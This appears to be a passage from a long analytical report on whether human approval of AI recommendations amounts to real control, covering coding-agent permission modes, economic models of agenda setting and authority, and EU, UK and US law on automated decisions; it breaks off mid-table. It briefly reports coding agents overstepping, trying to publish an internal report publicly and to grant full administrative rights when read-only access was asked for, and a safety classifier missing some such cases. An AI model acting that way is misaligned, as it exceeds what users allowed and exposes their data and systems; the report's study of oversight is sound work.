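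The test probably made users look somewhat less careful than they are in their own work. The testers had none of their own code or data at risk, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. But the result is consistent with how rarely the inexperienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions.

### Automated approval as the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Users who had set a different default kept it. Business customers who connect through other channels still had to switch auto mode on, though Anthropic planned to make it their default too. In October, it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on the individual and team plans.

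Under this default, a user no longer has the final say over each action. The agent carries out whatever the classifier allows. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software returns to manual approval. A user who wants a different mode now has to select it.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this change because it sells the agent, and customers get more use out of an agent that can work for hours without stopping. The company says business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code contributions. It also designed the experiment that compared people with its own product. This doesn't show that the results are wrong, but independent researchers have not repeated the test.

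The paper's evidence from real use is weaker than its experimental evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different kinds of work. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data, and an AI model graded the harm.

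Anthropic's own engineers have been more cautious about what the classifier can do. In March, they tested it on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses they examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change may not have agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

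A user who read the command would have an advantage here, because she knows what she meant. The engineers therefore wrote that auto mode could be a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, and that it should not replace careful human review of critical systems. Anthropic repeated this advice for high-stakes changes when it switched the default. But testers who saw one prompt after another seldom reviewed them carefully.

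### Fewer decisions, and what they leave out

Users reject an agent's requests more often when it asks about something larger. Claude Code can present a plan before starting a task, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

One likely reason is that users have more time to consider each plan than each prompt. A user who can spend 30 minutes a day on supervision has 18 seconds for each of 100 prompts, but six minutes for each of five plans. Plans also describe the work in ordinary language, and the user already has a view on what she wants done. Rejecting a plan takes little effort, because the agent has not built anything yet and the user can say what to change.

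But the two rejection rates don't measure how well users catch mistakes. A plan can be unsuitable in many ways without being dangerous, so a careful user would reject more plans than commands even if she paid equal attention to both. Nobody has planted a harmful step in a plan to see how many users notice it, as Anthropic did with commands.

Reviewing a plan also can't catch problems that arise later. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. In both cases, a person could have read and approved a sensible plan. A classifier blocked the actions because it checked each one when the agent attempted it.

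For coding agents, it seems best for people to decide on the plan and for software to check the individual steps, passing the few cases it can't settle to a person. This saves the user's attention for questions where her knowledge matters most, but it depends heavily on which cases the software passes on, since she won't see the others. She can still watch the agent and interrupt it, which an approval rate doesn't measure, but she can't do that if it works overnight.

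Public offices have less scope to combine decisions in this way. A manager could review a single rule, such as refusing every application without a rent receipt, far more thoroughly than a caseworker can review 60 files a day, and this would give the office more control over its policy. But each file concerns a different person, and the manager who approves the rule won't see that one applicant's missing receipt has since arrived.

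## What the AI decides before the person chooses

A caseworker could read every file, reject every recommendation she thought was wrong, and still decide much less than she seems to. She works on the files at the top of her queue, picks from the options on her screen and relies largely on the software's summary of the evidence. The software and the people who set it up have made several choices before she opens a file:

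| Choice already made | Example in the housing office |
|---|---|
| Which cases come up | The software ranks 200 open files, and she has time for 60 |
| Which options appear | The screen offers "award £800" and "refuse", but no smaller grant and no payment to the landlord |
| Their order and description | "Refuse" comes first, with the note "in line with guidance" |
| What evidence she sees | The summary mentions the missing receipt but not three years of rent paid on time |
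| What happens if she declines | The file goes to another team and the applicant waits six more weeks |

The UK Home Office defends its immigration tool by saying it only suggests which cases to prioritise. But if staff can't get through every case, the ranking determines which cases wait, without any official having to approve the delay.

An office system has a fixed list of options that a manager can look up and change, but a chatbot writes a new list for every question. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often AI-related options appeared among a model's top five suggestions on investments, studies, careers and start-ups, and how high they ranked. The study calls this prominence rather than bias because there is no authoritative standard for how often AI should appear. A student who asks a chatbot for five degree courses has no such standard either, so she can't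 tell whether a sixth should have been included.

The order of the options can influence the AI before the person sees anything. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) varied the position of hotels in a list of five. On average, models recommended a hotel 2.1 percentage points less often when it was listed second rather than first, and 3.7 points less often when it was listed fifth. For one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the advantage of first place was about 26 points. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an AI shopping agent chose the first option it saw in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when it had little other information. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), by contrast, 13 of 17 models were sensitive to order once the researchers had evened out differences between the products, and these models typically favoured the second product they viewed.

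In that last study, order shifted the human participants' choices by only about four points, which could be due to chance. Other research has found larger effects on people. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites eye-tracking and click studies in which people favoured the top of a list of search results. In its own comparison of independent choices, people had a stronger position bias than AI agents. So order can affect both what the model recommends and what the person chooses from its list.

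A system can also give no advice on some decisions. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, 2026) compared an AI that advised on every financial decision with one that advised only on some. Selective advice raised acceptance of the AI's advice among users who considered themselves experts and tended to lower it among those who did not.

### A right to refuse and a right to edit

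Political scientists and economists have studied how much power comes from choosing what others vote on. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) studied referendums on public budgets. A school superintendent, for example, proposes a budget, and if voters reject it, spending falls back to a level set by law. Romer and Rosenthal call the person who makes the proposal the agenda setter and assume that this person wants the largest budget that will pass. Since nobody else can make a proposal, voters can't choose the budget they would like best.

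The same reasoning works for one person and one piece of software. Suppose a pension saver has 70% of her money in shares and would like 40%. Her provider earns more from its own savings accounts, so it would like her to hold no shares at all. Its app makes one proposal, which she can accept or reject, and if she rejects it her money stays where it is. Assume that she judges any share x only by its distance from 40. She accepts when:

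|x − 40| ≤ |70 − 40|, which means any x from 10 to 70

The provider proposes 10%, the lowest figure she will accept. (If she would reject a proposal no better than what she has, the provider could propose 11%.) She ends up 30 points from what she wants, as far away as before, although she compared the two options correctly and nobody misled her.

Suppose the app also lets her change the figure. She can then replace 10 with 40 and get the outcome she wants, and the provider's preference no longer matters. If she could only refuse, she would be protected only from outcomes worse than her present position.

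The provider's power depends on how bad her present position is:

| Share she holds now | Outcome if she can only accept or reject | Outcome if she can edit |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 50% | 30% | 40% |
| 60% | 20% | 40% |
| 70% | 10% | 40% |
| 80% | 0% | 40% |

Romer and Rosenthal proved more generally that the worse the fallback is for voters, the more the agenda setter gains. Most voters may therefore be better off if the superintendent can raise some tax without asking them, because rejecting an excessive budget would no longer leave schools with no money. In Oregon, a school district's fallback was based on its 1916 spending, increased by 6% a year, so some districts had a much weaker position than others for reasons unrelated to their current needs.

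In the housing office, the fallback is the six-week wait, during which the applicant gets nothing. A caseworker who thinks £1,000 is right may therefore accept £800. If the office lengthened the wait, she would accept even worse recommendations, although the software had not changed.

In the model, the provider knows exactly what the saver wants. Suppose instead that the provider thinks her ideal is equally likely to be 40% or 50%. A saver with an ideal of 40% would accept 10%, but one with an ideal of 50% accepts only figures from 30% to 70%. Proposing 10% would therefore work half the time and leave her at 70% the other half, an average of 40%. Both savers would accept 30%, so the provider proposes that. The provider's uncertainty means that a saver whose ideal is 40% gets 30% instead of 10%, which is much closer to what she wants. An AI assistant that has learned her preferences over years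 of conversation would remove this protection if its developer wanted something different from what she wants.

A right to edit is also useless if the question never comes up. Suppose she still holds 70% and wants 40%, but the provider would like her to hold 60%. If she could edit any proposal, she would choose 40%, which is further from the provider's ideal than 70% is. The provider would do better to propose nothing, unless she can raise the question herself.

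*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) suggests that someone can also control a group's decision in some circumstances by controlling only the agenda, though the limits of those circumstances were not yet known. Nobody has shown how often AI products work like the pension app. Many chatbots let users ask for anything, but an office screen with two buttons, like a coding agent's approval prompt, is closer to the model.

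### Formal and real authority

The saver knew that she wanted 40%, but people often don't know what they want until they have looked into a question. In those cases, the adviser's influence comes from having done that work. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how one person can keep formal authority while real authority passes to another. One of its examples is a company whose shareholders have limited control over the board, and whose top executives often approve whatever projects the divisions send them.

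In the model, a principal has the right to decide and an agent advises her. Several projects look identical until somebody investigates them, and at least one would turn out very badly, so a principal who knows nothing would rather do nothing than pick at random. The principal finds out what the projects are worth with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. If she is informed, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the agent says. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his favourite, and she approves it because it is on average better for her than doing nothing. The agent therefore in effect decides with probability:

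(1 − E) × e

Suppose software recommends a decision on every file based on the data, and a caseworker has time to investigate only one file in ten. If she accepts the recommendation on the rest, the software in effect decides 90% of the cases, even though she has the final say in all of them.

| Chance that the person is informed (E) | Chance that the adviser is informed (e) | Person decides | Adviser in effect decides | Neither is informed |
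|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 90% | 10% | 0% |

In the model, a person who approves without looking need not be lazy or foolish. Suppose the best decision in a case is worth 100 to her, and the adviser's favourite is worth 80 to her on average. If her chance of finding the best decision herself (E) is 0.1, she averages 10 without an adviser. With an adviser who is always informed, she averages 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 80 = 82. She is much better off with the adviser, though the adviser in effect decides nine cases in ten.

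A good adviser also gives her less reason to inform herself. Without one, an extra percentage point of E is worth 1% of 100, or 1. With one, it is worth only 1% of the difference between her own best choice and the adviser's, which is 20, so she gains 0.2. This may help explain why participants in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues spent less time on statements when the AI was confident. Aghion and Tirole also list overload and urgent deadlines as reasons a principal loses real authority, and the Polish job counsellors faced both.

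One part of the theory applies poorly to software. In a company, a subordinate works harder on proposals when he expects the boss not to interfere, so the boss benefits from staying out of the details. Software doesn't work harder when its user is less likely to overrule it, so a manager can't defend an inattentive reviewer of AI recommendations by saying that the inattention encourages initiative.

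An uninformed person can keep some influence if she asks for the right evidence. Aghion and Tirole describe a case in which one project would harm the principal and the agent can prove which one it is. The principal can refuse to approve anything until the agent has ruled that project out. A caseworker could refuse to accept any recommendation unless the screen shows that the software has checked the morning's post. This works only for dangers she has thought of and evidence she can verify.

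### Truthful evidence that steers the decision

Verifiable evidence is still not a complete protection, because somebody chose which evidence to gather. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who must report the full result of his investigation honestly but can choose what to investigate. The judge knows that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. With no investigation, she convicts nobody, and with a perfect one, she convicts only the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor instead designs an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A defendant with that result is as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge convicts all 60, half of whom are innocent. She knows how the investigation works and why the prosecutor chose it, and she has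 reasoned correctly from a truthful report.

People who use an AI's summary of a case may be in a worse position than this judge, because they may not know how the software selects facts. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) models software that picks a few facts about each case to show a person. A sophisticated reader considers why the software chose those facts, while a naive reader takes them at face value and fills the gaps with a best guess. If a summary of a job application doesn't mention a degree, the sophisticated reader takes the omission into account and the naive one assumes that the applicant is typical.

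Choosing which facts to show can help the reader when the software's objective matches the reader's, as Guo and Spiess assume in their main model. In their simulation with about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul, choosing up to ten facts to suit each home cut the loss from wrong judgments by more than half compared with always showing the same facts. This also worked better than showing all 43 facts other than the price, because some extra facts misled the simulated readers more than they helped. But a selection designed for sophisticated readers can work arbitrarily badly for naive ones. Guo and Spiess also note that a designer with other aims could deceive people by showing only accurate facts and leaving out the most relevant ones.

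### The argument that recommending preserves control

Many people feel safer with AI that recommends than with AI that acts. The reasoning behind this can be set out in four premises:

1. Nothing the software recommends takes effect unless the person accepts it.
2. The person can decline any recommendation she thinks is wrong.
3. She can tell when a recommendation is wrong.
4. If she approves only what she doesn't think is wrong, the outcome follows her judgment.

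The conclusion is that a system that only recommends leaves the person in control.

When people keep the final decision, usually nothing takes effect until they accept it, and this is valuable. A coding agent that has to wait for approval can't delete a project while its user is asleep. The exceptions are recommendations that have become defaults and cases in which the software recommends nothing. For example, an applicant at the bottom of the queue keeps waiting even though nobody accepted a recommendation to make her wait.

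A person usually has the right to decline, but declining may take effort or expose her to blame, as it did for the Polish counsellors. If she declines, she gets the fallback, which may be worse than a recommendation she thinks is wrong.

Whether people can tell that a recommendation is wrong depends on how much they know about the case (E in Aghion and Tirole's model). E seems to have been low in many of the experiments with planted errors, and it could also fall over time. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. In their account, firms that keep strict human oversight fall behind competitors that don't, and people stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over. Politicians might still "ostensibly make the decisions" while relying on AI for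 advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Any review of that advice might depend on AI as well.

This argument is about where present incentives could lead, and it doesn't measure how far the process has gone. Kulveit and colleagues list ways to measure it, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The part about advice could hold without dramatic progress, though, because it requires only that reviewers become less informed while advisers become more informed. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a better adviser gives the reviewer a reason to learn less.

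The last premise would be doubtful even if the other three were true. The pension saver accepted 10% because it was no worse than 70%. She could decline, she understood both options and nothing happened without her consent, yet the provider chose the outcome from the range she would tolerate. A person who approves an outcome finds it at least as good as the fallback, but she might not have chosen it herself.

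### Asking again, asking elsewhere and ignoring the advice

Defenders of the argument can reply that real people can ask for options beyond the first proposal, which is easy with a chatbot. The saver can type "what about 40%?", which gives her something close to a right to edit. This reply largely answers the agenda-setter problem for people who know roughly what they want.

It works less well for someone who has no figure in mind, because the further options come from the same source. Asking for another proposal may not help either. Suppose the app will make two proposals and she can only accept or reject each. She knows the second will be 10%, because it is the last and she will accept it. She therefore gains nothing by rejecting the first, so the provider can propose 10% straight away.

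She could also consult a second adviser. If one provider wants her to hold no shares and another wants her to hold only shares, each must offer something closer to 40% than the other does to win her agreement, so competition pushes both offers to 40%. But if both providers want her to hold no shares, neither gains by offering more than 10%, so both offer 10%. A second opinion protects her only if the second adviser's aims or mistakes differ from the first's, and two apps with different names may run on the same model.

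When many people use one model, its recommendations push them all in the same direction. The mistakes of a million savers deciding without it would partly cancel out, because some would take too much risk and others too little. Suppose an update leads a widely used model to recommend 10 percentage points more in shares, and savers follow it as far as those in the South Korean experiment did, with a pass-through of 37%. If a million people have £40,000 each, the update moves about £1.5 billion into shares, although every saver made her own decision. Choices may also become more alike. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) reports that LLM-based agents make people's choices less distinctive and less diverse. Those agents chose on people's behalf, so advice alone probably has a smaller effect.

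The third reply is that people can ignore the advice, and they often do. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), participants played a negotiation game with an AI that could advise them, coach them or negotiate for them. They bypassed it entirely in 45% to 57% of turns. Those with an adviser made more cautious proposals than it suggested, and those with a coach largely ignored its feedback. They seem to have had real control, though they gave up some material gain, apparently to stay on better terms with the other players.

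In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to an AI chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. Participants judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donation decisions didn't differ between the groups. Seeming convincing is therefore weak evidence that an adviser changes decisions. Human advice made no difference either, so the participants may have had firm views about giving. A pension saver or a caseworker with an unfamiliar file may not have firm views about their own decisions, so the result may not apply to them.

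However, a person who ignores a recommendation doesn't get back an option that the software left out or a file that it ranked last.

### Why advice can reach more decisions than delegation

People seem less guarded about taking an AI's advice than about handing it a task. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 121 people in the US and UK which of three AI advisers, if any, they would use for hypothetical tasks such as answering a hostile comment or screening job candidates. Across the same six tasks, participants chose no adviser in 12% of cases when the AI would only be consulted and in 38% when it would act for them. The figure was 27% for a different set of tasks, in which the AI would draft messages they could edit before sending. Participants didn't see what the AI would advise or do.

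On these figures, an AI that advises would reach 88% of decisions and an AI that acts would reach 62%. If the AI that acts fully determines the outcomes it handles, the adviser would have the same overall influence at a pass-through of 62/88, or about 70%. The South Korean savers were well below that level, while a caseworker who investigates one file in ten would be above it. Restricting AI to advice therefore reduces its influence in some settings but could increase its influence in others by making people more willing to use it.

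Park and colleagues also found that people often prefer an adviser that shares their values but not their likely decision. The researchers first measured participants' values, then showed them advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare a work presentation. In 40% of choices, participants preferred to ask the adviser that used their own values to argue for the option those values seemed to count against. For someone who puts friendship first, this adviser would argue that staying home avoids overextending herself and so helps to sustain the friendship. In 31%, participants preferred the adviser that shared both their values and their likely decision. An AI that knows a person's values can thus describe either option as the one that fits them. The study didn't measure whether participants followed the advice.

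### A test of control

These cases suggest measuring a person's control over a decision by how far the outcome follows her judgment when the recommendation varies, not by whether she makes the final choice. To apply this test, researchers need to know how decisions change when only the recommendation changes and when only the case changes.

Suppose two housing offices use the same software. In each office, researchers randomly vary the software's recommendation for comparable files. They establish which decision each file supports by having the same staff judge similar files without the software.

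| What the file supports | What the software recommends | Awards per 100 files, office A | Awards per 100 files, office B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Award | Award | 92 | 90 |
| Award | Refusal | 84 | 30 |
| Refusal | Award | 16 | 80 |
| Refusal | Refusal | 8 | 20 |

In office A, changing the recommendation changes 8 decisions in 100, while changing the file changes 76. In office B, changing the recommendation changes 60 and changing the file changes 10. Caseworkers have most of the control in office A and little in office B, but this difference would barely show in their acceptance rates. If the software is right about 95% of files, and half of all files support an award, staff accept about 88% of recommendations in office A and about 85% in office B.

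The test needs both comparisons, because a caseworker who refuses every applicant isn't influenced by the software's recommendations, but she isn't judging the files either.

The right to refuse a proposal gives a person less control than the right to edit it. When the pension saver can only accept or reject, she ends up with exactly what is proposed, whether that is 10%, 20% or 30%. Within the range she will accept, pass-through is 1, meaning the outcome changes by as much as the proposal does, and her own judgment determines only where that range ends. When she can edit, she chooses 40% whichever of the three is proposed.

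An experiment that varied only the recommendation would miss influence like the prosecutor's. He recommends nothing, but his choice of investigation raised convictions from 30 to 60 in 100. Researchers would therefore also have to vary which options are listed, their order, the evidence shown and what happens if the person declines. They could do this without giving anyone bad advice. For example, an office could randomise between two reasonable summaries of a file, much as Lee and colleagues did with admissions scores.

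A low score on the test isn't always a reason to worry. Someone who knows little about investing may copy an AI's portfolio because she expects it to be better than her own, much as people follow an accountant's advice on tax. She no longer controls the individual investments, but she may still control which adviser she uses, and the same test applies to that choice. The outcome still depends on her judgment if she would notice her provider switching to a model that recommended far more risk and would move her money. If she would stay with either model, the provider decides how much risk she takes.

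## What the law counts as a human decision

The two housing offices in the last section differed in how far outcomes followed the caseworkers' own judgment. Courts and regulators rarely have evidence of that kind, but they still have to determine whether a person made a decision, because many legal protections apply only when no person did.

If software in an EU country refuses an application for housing support by itself, the applicant can usually ask how it reached that result, have a person review the refusal, and contest it. The applicant may lose those rights if a caseworker refuses the application on the software's recommendation. An office could therefore take its software outside these rules by having a member of staff press an accept button, if the law counts that as a human decision.

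Many partly automated decisions in the UK are still subject to human review and transparency duties under other laws, according to LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local councils.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces rules against decisions by machine to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from relying solely on automated processing to assess a person's behaviour. The EU adopted a broader rule in 1995 and carried it into Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

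Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect, and refusing an online credit application has a similarly significant one. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

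According to Rijo, the EU's data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review", for a decision not to count as "solely" automated.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under Article 22 and the GDPR's information rules, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority found that software had suspended drivers suspected of fraud, such as taking needless detours, and had sometimes permanently removed drivers with low ratings. Uber denies ever automating permanent removals and plans to appeal, according to Newsbeast's Greek news report *Πρόστιμο 825 εκατ. ευρώ στην Uber για αυτοματοποιημένες διακοπές συνεργασίας με οδηγούς*. Uber also says that people are now involved in such decisions, as Biçer (2026) reports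 in *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*. Whether their involvement satisfies Article 22 depends on what they do.

### How a credit score became a decision

The leading case on people who rely on software is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the EU's highest court, the CJEU. It is usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman, OQ, a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

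The German court handling her case asked whether the score itself could be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU answered yes, in four steps:

1. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and its preamble suggests a broad meaning that includes measures affecting a person. The word can therefore cover a calculated score.
2. SCHUFA's software calculated the score from personal data, so the score was "based solely on automated processing".
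3. The score affected OQ significantly, because the German court had found that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low.
4. A narrower reading would leave a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it because banks generally don't have the details.

On the CJEU's reading, the decision had already been made when the score reached the bank's staff, so the court did not ask how carefully they considered the application. Article 22 then prohibits the scoring unless one of the exceptions applies.

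The classification also determines what people can find out. In February 2025, the CJEU ruled in case C-203/22 that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company that claims trade secrecy must submit the claim to the authority or court instead of refusing to answer. Rijo reports that an Austrian court then gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

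### Recommendations that people nearly always follow

The SCHUFA reasoning seems to apply to a recommendation at least as well as to a score, since a recommendation names the action to take. If caseworkers refuse almost every application marked "refuse", a court could treat the recommendation as the decision, even though every caseworker was free to reject it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) interpret the ruling this way, arguing that it matters whether the final decision was decisively based on the automated one, even if the person responsible had real power to decide otherwise.

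A court could limit the SCHUFA ruling to cases like OQ's, which involved three parties. The gap in the fourth step arose because one company held the calculation and another refused the loan, whereas a housing office that runs its own software can explain both the calculation and the refusal. The first three steps, however, don't depend on the number of parties.

The CJEU also set no numerical threshold for when a decision draws "strongly" on a score. Polish job counsellors, who changed 0.58% of profiles, seem much closer to that threshold than Swedish caseworkers, who departed from 13.5% of recommendations. Even in the Polish case, a law with suitable safeguards could have authorised the automated decision.

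The finding about "almost all cases" is also a kind of acceptance rate, so it doesn't show how many of these applicants the banks would have refused without the score. The CJEU took the German court's finding as given and had no reason to examine this question. An office accused of breaching Article 22 could raise it by showing how its staff decide similar files without the recommendation.

### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

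Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include credit scoring, education, public services and asylum. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely too much on it, which Article 14 calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias.

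Article 14 does not apply yet. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, two people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Skitka's student pairs made about as many errors as students working alone, which is a reason not to expect too much from this rule. But those pairs monitored the instruments together, and separate checks may work better.

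Laux and Ruschemeier find a mismatch between who has the duty and who can affect automation bias. Article 14 requires the provider, who controls the interface and the instructions, to make awareness of the bias possible. But the bias arises in the organisation that uses the system. This organisation, the deployer, controls workload, staffing, training and whether anyone gets into trouble for overriding a recommendation. Article 26 requires the deployer to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the two articles belong together, so deployers should also have to counter the bias as far as they control its causes.

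Providers might try to meet the duty by adding a notice. The experiments on wrong recommendations give mixed evidence on whether that would help. Explaining automation bias to Skitka's students led them to follow fewer wrong instructions, but the physicians in Pakistan made errors despite 20 hours of training. Laux and Ruschemeier also worry that a provider anxious to comply could encourage reviewers to distrust correct output, and that some of the harm would fall on applicants. They suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this risk because they valued human autonomy, even if it meant some human error.

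Proving a breach would be hard, because awareness is a state of mind and one bad decision is rarely enough to show that bias caused it. Testing an office's reviewers experimentally would give better evidence, but Laux and Ruschemeier expect this to be too slow and expensive for most legal disputes. They think courts will rely on experts who examine working conditions and time stamps. A log of 300 files accepted at four seconds each would be strong evidence that nobody read them. Four minutes each would prove much less, since a file can be open without anyone reading it.

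It can also be unclear whether the reviewer made a mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier use a hiring example in which the provider considers its system fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the provider's test. A reviewer might reasonably accept the result anyway, because selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal and EU discrimination law doesn't use a fixed 80% rule. An expert would struggle to say whether the reviewer had used her own judgment or deferred to the software.

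Some systems may fall outside Article 14 because a provider can assess its own system as not high-risk. This exception can apply, for example, if the system only checks a completed human assessment and isn't meant to influence it without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on such a system whatever its purpose. The exception does not cover systems that profile people.

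An office that complies with the AI Act may still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that this could happen even when the office trains its reviewers and warns them about automation bias, if the recommendation determines the result in practice.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed this part of it. Since 5 February 2026, under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling.

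Organisations may now make significant automated decisions for most purposes if they tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The ICO, the UK regulator, describes the change as a move from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*).

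The ICO's March 2026 draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, explains the new test. The person must consider the relevant data, understand the system's limits, and have the authority to change the outcome before it takes effect. This applies to every decision, so spot checks aren't enough. Entering the data or designing the system doesn't count either. Under this guidance, choosing which answer to tick would not by itself have made Polish counsellors meaningfully involved, even though they had most influence over a profile at that point.

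The ICO has also applied the test to recruitment, in *Meaningful human involvement*. It reports that most employers it dealt with believed their software only supported decisions, because a manager looked at the scores and picked the candidates. But the ICO often found that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates. In its example, software marks candidates red, amber or green, and the manager reads the green applications but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked on each one.

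Limited time makes this pattern almost inevitable. Suppose a manager has ten hours for 600 applications and spends five minutes on each of the 100 that the software marked green. That leaves 100 minutes for the other 500, or 12 seconds each. The manager makes human decisions about some candidates and automated decisions about others. An average acceptance rate for the whole process would hide this difference.

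A high rate of agreement with the system does not by itself make decisions solely automated. In earlier advice, described in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the ICO warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. A reviewer who read every file and accepted the system's recommendation in 96 of 100 would still meet the standard if she had records to prove she had read them. Privacy International's complaint about the Home Office's IPIC tool raises the question of whether the human review is genuine.

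The test for meaningful human involvement is not yet settled. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the consultation on the draft closed in May 2026, and the statutory code is not expected to take effect until 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, specifying that particular cases do or do not have meaningful human involvement.

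The Act sets a much lower standard for human involvement in decisions by the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision", so a reject button would be enough to avoid that label even if nobody used it.

### *State v. Loomis* and the written warnings

American law has no general equivalent of Article 22, so the best-known ruling comes from a criminal case. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed the sentence of Eric Loomis, whom prosecutors had linked to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The COMPAS tool rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.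 Loomis argued that using the score was unfair because he could not examine how its developer calculated it and because it described groups of offenders rather than him.

The court upheld the sentence and ruled that a judge may consider such a score as long as it is not determinative. The judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. The trial judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the court accepted this.

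The court also required any report that gives a judge COMPAS scores to include written warnings that the company keeps its method secret, that the scores compare defendants with a national sample that nobody had validated for Wisconsin, and that some studies suggest the tool may overrate the risk of minority offenders. It also required warnings that the tool needs continual updating and was not designed for sentencing.

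These warnings tell a judge to be careful with a score of "high", but not whether to discount it by a tenth or ignore it. The requirement for independent reasons is also easy to meet, since almost any serious case offers some. Judges in Maryland had plenty of facts about each offence, yet mistakes in the recommended sentence changed the sentences they passed.

The CJEU looked at what usually happens to people with low scores, while the Wisconsin court looked at one judge's account of one sentencing decision. A judge can wrongly believe that a score made no difference, just as the pilots who shut down a healthy engine were wrong about how they would respond to an alert.

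The tests can give opposite results for the same behaviour. Consider a caseworker who accepts every recommended refusal without opening the file, but could find a plausible reason for each one afterwards:

| Test | Result if it applied to her refusals |
|---|---|
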